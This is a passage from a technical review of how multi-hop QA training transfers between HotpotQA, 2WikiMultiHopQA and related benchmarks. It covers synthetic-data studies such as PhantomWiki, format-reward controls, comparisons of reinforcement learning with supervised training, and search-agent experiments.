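Transfer from 2WikiMultiHopQA to HotpotQA has been studied less. *Optimizing Question Semantic Space for Dynamic Retrieval-Augmented Multi-hop Question Answering* (2025) describes Q-DREAM, a retrieval system trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA and then applied directly to HotpotQA. With ChatGPT writing the answers, it scored 17.5 F1 points above the next best method. But the rival methods differ from Q-DREAM in design as well as training, so the result doesn't show how much of the lead came from training on 2WikiMultiHopQA. An untrained version of Q-DREAM, or one trained on HotpotQA, would be a better comparison.

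An agent may do well on both benchmarks without training on either. R-Search, from *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Reasoning towards Multi-Step Multi-Source Search in Large Language Models* (2025), was not trained on Wikipedia-based questions. It scored 35.3 on HotpotQA and 45.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 31.2 and 37.2 for Search-R1 in the same table. Shortcuts learned from HotpotQA can't explain R-Search's scores. However, R-Search didn't use the fixed copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 searches, so some of its advantage may come from better sources.

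*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* presents a method that predicts which hops lack the facts they need and searches again for those hops. The method improved accuracy on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA stayed at about 79%. Retraining the predictor on 2WikiMultiHopQA, to test whether poor transfer was the cause, raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. In the earlier formula, $s_B - s_0$ was almost zero, so there was hardly any gain to transfer. A lack of gain on a new benchmark can therefore mean that the method has nothing to fix there.

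In the same study, the system failed to extract the needed fact on 2.7% of comparison questions and 16.6% of multi-step ones. The predictor flagged 54% of all hops, so most of its warnings must have been false alarms.

Training on synthetic multi-hop questions in the style of CUAD, a dataset of legal contracts, also transferred poorly. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) reports that this training raised Qwen3-32B's F1 by 16% to 18% on the matching test. When the model answered without documents, its F1 on 3,500 HotpotQA bridge questions rose only from 23.0 to 23.6. On MuSiQue it rose from 13.1 to at most 13.7, which could be chance. The paper attributes most of the gain on the matching test to learning a style of answer and citation.

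That reading is plausible, but the models had to recall every fact from memory, so the transfer test could not show whether they had learned to join facts in supplied text. Testing the same models in HotpotQA's distractor setting, which supplies the passages, would be more informative.

### Beyond Wikipedia questions

MuSiQue and Bamboogle are harder to answer with shortcuts than the older HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but agents usually answer them with the same Wikipedia search tool. Gains on them show that an agent can handle other multi-hop questions, but not that it can search sources less orderly than Wikipedia.

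Even within this family, gains can shrink sharply outside the training benchmarks. R1-Searcher trained a Llama model on 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The model improved on an earlier system by 48.2% on HotpotQA, 21.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.0% on Bamboogle, as scored by a judge. The Bamboogle improvement is too small to distinguish from chance on 125 questions, though the paper describes the results as strong generalisation.

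*LiveBrowseComp* found that current web-browsing agents based more than half of their queries on their own guesses rather than on anything they had retrieved. The agents scored 25 to 40 points lower on its questions about recent facts than on the older BrowseComp benchmark, although people needed about as much effort for both. The agents' ranking on BrowseComp also did not reliably predict their ranking on the new benchmark.

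These were large general-purpose agents, so the result doesn't directly measure what training on HotpotQA adds. But it suggests a limit on how widely the gains might transfer. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA ask about people, films and places that a model has often read about, so it can guess a useful query before finding anything. An agent trained under those conditions may not have learned how to search when it doesn't know where to start.

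## Training on invented facts and testing on both benchmarks

If a model trains only on invented facts, a higher score on HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA can't come from facts it learned in that training. It might train on questions such as "Who is the friend of the child of Alvaro Smock?", where a program has invented Smock and the people connected to him. Facts about Smock don't help the model work out which band Andrew Wood sang in before Mother Love Bone. If its HotpotQA score still rises, the training must have changed how it handles questions and text.

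When training on one benchmark improves results on the other, the cause may be their shared comparison templates or their shared way of finding distractors. Training on invented data also rules out these two explanations, because a program that writes about made-up families uses neither. But a model could still get better at using real facts that it had learned from Wikipedia before this training.

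### Four kinds of invented data

Kabra and colleagues ran this experiment in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*. They took four small language models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each on 10,000 questions from each of four programs:

| Training data | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| PhantomWiki | Read articles about 25 invented people and follow a chain through one to nine of them |
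| GSM-∞ | Solve a word problem that takes 2 to 20 arithmetic operations |
| Family relationships | Read who married whom and which children they had, then name the relation between two people |
| Knights and knaves | Work out which of two to six people always lie, using only what they say |

PhantomWiki is the closest to HotpotQA. The model gets all 25 articles with each question, so most of the text is irrelevant, as in the distractor setting. A question can have several answers, though. Smock has two children and each has several friends, so the model has to find both children and list all their friends.

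Kabra and colleagues trained the models with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question, and rewarded only the final answer. They then tested the models on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, CofCA and the real-name version of SynthWorlds. Every prompt included the gold paragraphs, mixed with distractors.

The reported gains cover all five benchmarks and are largest for the smallest model. After PhantomWiki training, Qwen3-0.6B's F1 rose by a relative 56% to 131%, depending on the benchmark. It started at 36 on HotpotQA and 37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so it must have reached at least about 56 and 58.

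Arithmetic training raised the same model's score on HotpotQA from 36 to 48. This 12-point gain is at most about three-fifths of the gain from PhantomWiki. The larger Qwen3-1.7B rose from 59 to 67 with arithmetic training.

On both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, training on the benchmark's own questions still gave the largest gain for the same number of training questions. This is expected, because a model trained on those questions also learns the benchmark's wording and the kind of answer it requires. PhantomWiki also lacks comparison questions, which make up almost half of 2WikiMultiHopQA.

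### Rewarding only the format

A model can gain many points just by learning to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it. To measure this, Kabra and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for placing an answer between the required tags, whether or not it was right. These are the F1 scores, with standard errors of about 2 points or less:

| Model | HotpotQA, before | After | 2WikiMultiHopQA, before | After |
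|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 | 64 | 64 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 48 | 47 | 66 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 43 | 14 | 30 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained 41 points on HotpotQA without any reward for correct answers. If a paper had reported only this model's scores before and after training on invented facts, it would have been easy to mistake a formatting problem for a reasoning problem.

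The other three models already used the tags, so Kabra and colleagues conclude that all of these models' gains from invented data must come from learning to combine facts. For Qwen3-0.6B, the control rules out the tags as the main cause, since they added 2 points on HotpotQA and arithmetic added 12. It doesn't rule them out for Qwen3-1.7B, which gained 5 points from the format reward and 7 from arithmetic, a difference that could easily be chance.

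The control also does not account for answer length. A correct answer written as a full sentence would earn the full format reward but get a lower F1 score. Training on the invented datasets rewards short, exact answers, so it could teach a model to drop the extra words. Scoring the answers with a judge would show how much this affects the results.

Phi-4-mini-reasoning lost 18 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA when trained with the format reward, so that reward is not a neutral baseline. Training that ignores whether answers are correct can make a model worse, and that loss could hide a benefit from better formatting.

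### Worked solutions or trial and error

The arithmetic problems come with worked solutions, so Kabra and colleagues could compare reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which the model learned to reproduce those solutions.

| Model and test | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, arithmetic accuracy | 2 | 77 | 65 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, HotpotQA F1 | 36 | 40 | 48 |
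| Qwen3-1.7B, arithmetic accuracy | 14 | 77 | 85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HotpotQA F1 | 59 | 58 | 67 |

Supervised training gave the smaller model a higher arithmetic score than reinforcement learning did, but a lower HotpotQA score. Doing well on the training task is therefore not enough for transfer. Kabra and colleagues infer that supervised training overfits to the task, while reinforcement learning teaches models to combine facts.

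Supervised training and reinforcement learning could give different results on HotpotQA because of how they affect the model's writing, even if neither taught it anything new about combining facts. The worked solutions used in supervised training are in a terse notation, such as "Define adult wolf in Maple Creek as r; so r = 2." Training on them pushes the model towards writing like this, which is little use for a question about a film director. Reinforcement learning lets the model keep its own way of writing and strengthens whatever already led to right answers. Supervised training on solutions in ordinary English would be a fairer comparison.

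### Harder questions and intermediate answers

Kabra and colleagues also tested models on PhantomWiki questions about new sets of people and on new arithmetic problems, some of them harder than any in training. Scores rose at every level of difficulty as training went on. The models can't have memorised the invented people, and what they learned extends to longer chains. But the new questions used the same templates as the old ones, so the test provides little evidence of how the models would handle freely written questions.

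In the other test, Kabra and colleagues checked whether the reasoning the models wrote on MuSiQue and CofCA contained the answers to the intermediate steps, which both datasets supply. As training went on, more of Qwen3-0.6B's responses contained these answers, as we'd expect if the model had started to follow the chain. However, the measure only counts whether a name appears, so a model that wrote more, or listed more of the people in the paragraphs, would also do better. The effect was smaller for the larger models on CofCA. Kabra and colleagues didn't run this test on 2WikiMultiHopQA, although its evidence triples would have allowed it.

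### Did the models learn to combine facts?

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model already learned in its original training. Kabra and colleagues reply that a model can't have already learned facts about an invented world, so the models must have learned to combine facts as a general skill. This rules out remembered facts, but the models may have had the skill before reinforcement learning. A model with no stored facts about Alvaro Smock may already have been able to find his children and then their friends, though unreliably.

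Reinforcement learning depends on such occasional successes, because a model learns little from a question on which all its attempts fail. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B solved 2.4% of the arithmetic problems. If they were all equally hard, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.024)^{16} \approx 0.32$$

Most of the successes were probably on the shortest problems. Kabra and colleagues deliberately included easy questions so that models would earn some rewards early. Training may then have extended the skill to longer problems, so the untrained model may not already have had the full skill. Sampling the untrained model many times on each HotpotQA question would help test this. If the right answer nearly always appeared among the attempts, the training mainly made the model more reliable.

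The models may also have learned to read the prompt more carefully. In all four datasets, a model has to rely on the prompt because its memory contains nothing relevant. PhantomWiki also gives it practice at ignoring irrelevant articles. Huang and colleagues found that training on 2WikiMultiHopQA helped a model much more when distractors were present than when they weren't. Kabra and colleagues tested only with distractors, so their results can't distinguish improvement at selecting relevant text from improvement at combining facts.

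This explanation is possible for both benchmarks. *MuSiQue*'s single-paragraph model scored above 60 after training on each of them, so a model could improve from 36 to 56 without combining facts from different paragraphs.

It makes sense that training on arithmetic problems produces gains. The program that writes the problems starts from a graph in which each quantity depends on others, so the model has to work out one number and use it in the next step. Following a chain of people likewise requires the model to identify one person and use that answer to find the next.

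This account doesn't explain knights-and-knaves puzzles as well. To solve one, a model might assume that Logan tells the truth and check whether the other statements fit. It doesn't have to identify an unnamed person and then find a fact about them. If training on these puzzles improves HotpotQA scores, at least part of the benefit must come from something broader than learning to follow a chain. The models might be keeping better track of their conclusions, or checking more of the text before they answer.

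The strongest test would use complete competing chains, like the ones Tao and colleagues built, because a model couldn't choose between them just by reading single sentences carefully.

What the models learned probably applies more to facts in the prompt than to facts in memory. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, even adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning didn't help models combine memorised facts about people held out from the combined training.

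### Search agents from an invented world

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents that had to search the invented articles because they didn't receive them with the question. The team, which overlapped with the earlier one, generated 1,000 connected fictional people and about 55,000 questions of up to seven hops. For comparison, they trained other agents on 55,000 real questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the mixture that Search-R1 used.

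These are F1 scores for one training run of each agent. Each benchmark's own paragraphs served as the search corpus.

| Agent | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | SynthWorlds, real names | SynthWorlds, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 40.1 | 30.3 | 17.7 | 9.9 |
| 3B, invented world | 61.5 | 56.0 | 35.9 | 34.8 |
| 3B, real questions | 65.9 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 44.2 | 29.1 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
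| 7B, invented world | 62.2 | 65.0 | 40.3 | 41.8 |
| 7B, real questions | 74.1 | 71.0 | 43.2 | 33.8 |

None of the agents were trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On that benchmark, training on the invented world produced 80% of the gain that training on real questions did for the 3B agent, and 86% for the 7B agent. An agent can therefore improve greatly on 2WikiMultiHopQA without seeing any HotpotQA questions, which makes it less likely that shared wording or shared distractor cues explain most of the transfer between the two benchmarks.

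Kabra, Selvam and colleagues attribute the remaining lead of agents trained on real questions to memorised Wikipedia facts. The last two columns support this in part. With invented names, the agents trained in the invented world did about as well as with real ones, while those trained on real questions did 9 to 13 points worse. But training on real questions didn't measurably add facts, since the 7B model's accuracy on PopQA, a test of factual recall, was 16.5% before and 16.4% after. These agents probably relied more on facts they already knew. On HotpotQA, practice with the benchmark's own questions must also have helped.

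Some of the gain over the untrained models came from learning more basic skills. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 16.8 to 55.8 on HotpotQA, and its low starting score suggests that before training it often failed to use the search tool or give a usable answer. The Qwen agents also learned to make more searches when a question had more hops. Phi-4-mini didn't learn to do this, yet it gained 11.5 points on HotpotQA and 20.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

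The team also varied the types of invented questions. Plain chain questions produced most of the transfer. Adding age comparisons, such as whether one person's friend is older than another's sister, helped mainly with real comparison questions. This suggests that the training didn't teach a single general skill at combining facts, since the type of question the agents practised mattered so much.

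Adding descriptive details to the training questions made transfer to real questions worse. When a question mentioned a rare hobby or an exact date of birth, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search tool, which returned the right article. Invented facts prevent a model from relying on memory, but they can still contain shortcuts like this one. The agents kept searching this way on real questions. One MuSiQue question asks which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". An agent trained with the added details searched for the whole question, tried several rewordings and answered "Too Late for Goodbyes", which is Julian Lennon's own song. An agent trained on plain chains identified Lennon, searched again and found "Hey Jude".

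*SearchGym* (2026) also trains agents in a made-up encyclopedia. One of its examples is a real question about an architecture firm connected with "Marquette". The trained agent used the search results to place it in Marquette, Michigan, while a competing agent settled on the better-known Marquette Building in Chicago. This is a single chosen example, but it is consistent with the idea that such training makes agents rely less on what they remember.

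### Practising on a stack before learning language

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data without people or stories before it had learned any language. The task used a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. For example, a sequence might add A, add B, remove one item and add C. The model has to predict what remains, which is A and C.

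This warm-up amounted to about 1% of the later language training. The models were tiny, with 135 or 360 million parameters. After language training, each model trained on 20,000 questions from a benchmark and then answered new ones directly, without written reasoning. These are the F1 scores for the smaller size:

| Order of training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 41.3 | 50.4 | 38.1 |
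| Stack, then language | 43.5 | 51.2 | 42.0 |
| Language, then stack (best of three settings) | 40.6 | 50.0 | 37.9 |

At the larger size, the warm-up raised scores on HotpotQA and MuSiQue but left scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA largely unchanged. It helped with chain questions and had no clear effect on comparison questions. In a separate task, small models had to follow up to four links through a shuffled list of pairs. Models that had practised on the stack learned to do this almost perfectly, while models trained only on language still failed on some four-link questions.

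Models warmed up on almost the same exercise with a queue, where the first item added is the first to come off, did worse than models with no warm-up. So practice at keeping track of a list isn't enough to produce the benefit. Shinnick and colleagues also replaced the stack-trained weights with random ones of similar size, and most of the benefit on the link-following task disappeared.

The benchmark results are weak evidence about combining facts, because the scores are low. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, they are about what a model can score without seeing the question, and on HotpotQA, they are far below what a model can score by reading one paragraph at a time. The pattern across question types is more informative than the totals, since a general improvement in reading should also have raised scores on comparison questions.

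The last row of the table seems to conflict with Kabra and colleagues' results, because their models benefited from invented data after language training. But the two studies used different methods. Shinnick and colleagues trained the models to predict the contents of the stack, which is closer to the supervised training that also failed to transfer from arithmetic. Kabra and colleagues' models could also write out their steps, so they only needed to use an ability more reliably. A model that has to answer immediately must do all the steps internally, which may be harder to change late in training.

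### Larger models and contrary results

Kabra and colleagues found less consistent gains for Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started with higher scores. Because memory was limited, Qwen3-4B made only eight attempts per question and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only four, instead of 16. Each also had only one training run per dataset. Weaker training may therefore explain some of the difference. The 7B search agents in *PhantomEnvironments* improved a lot, but they had to learn to search as well as read.

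The clearest contrary result comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 7B and 8B models to find shortest paths and to tell whether two points in a network are connected. A shortest path looks more like a multi-hop chain than a puzzle about liars does. Yet reinforcement learning from the original models hardly changed accuracy on two multi-hop tests:

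| Model and test | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement learning, two reward schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrategyQA | 70.2 | 61.5 | 70.4 and 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Knowledge Crosswords | 50.4 | 26.8 | 49.2 and 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, StrategyQA | 72.2 | 62.4 | 70.9 and 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Knowledge Crosswords | 50.8 | 29.6 | 50.9 and 50.6 |

Zhang and colleagues used only about 1,000 training problems and didn't test on HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA, so their results don't refute the earlier one. They do show that training on multi-step problems doesn't automatically help a model answer other multi-step questions. Supervised training seriously hurt performance in their experiments, which is consistent with its weak transfer from arithmetic and, in *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, from synthetic contract questions.

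The benefits of reinforcement learning may not carry over to harder problems. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that they can collapse when problems differ from those in training, even in a controlled synthetic setting. Kabra and colleagues, however, saw steady gains on harder questions, so the outcome seems to depend on the task and on which strategy the model learns.

The reinforcement-learning experiments by Kabra's two teams and by Zhang and colleagues all used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Current large models already answer most questions in both benchmarks correctly when given all the evidence. Even if training on invented facts improved how these larger models combine evidence, their scores would have little room to rise.
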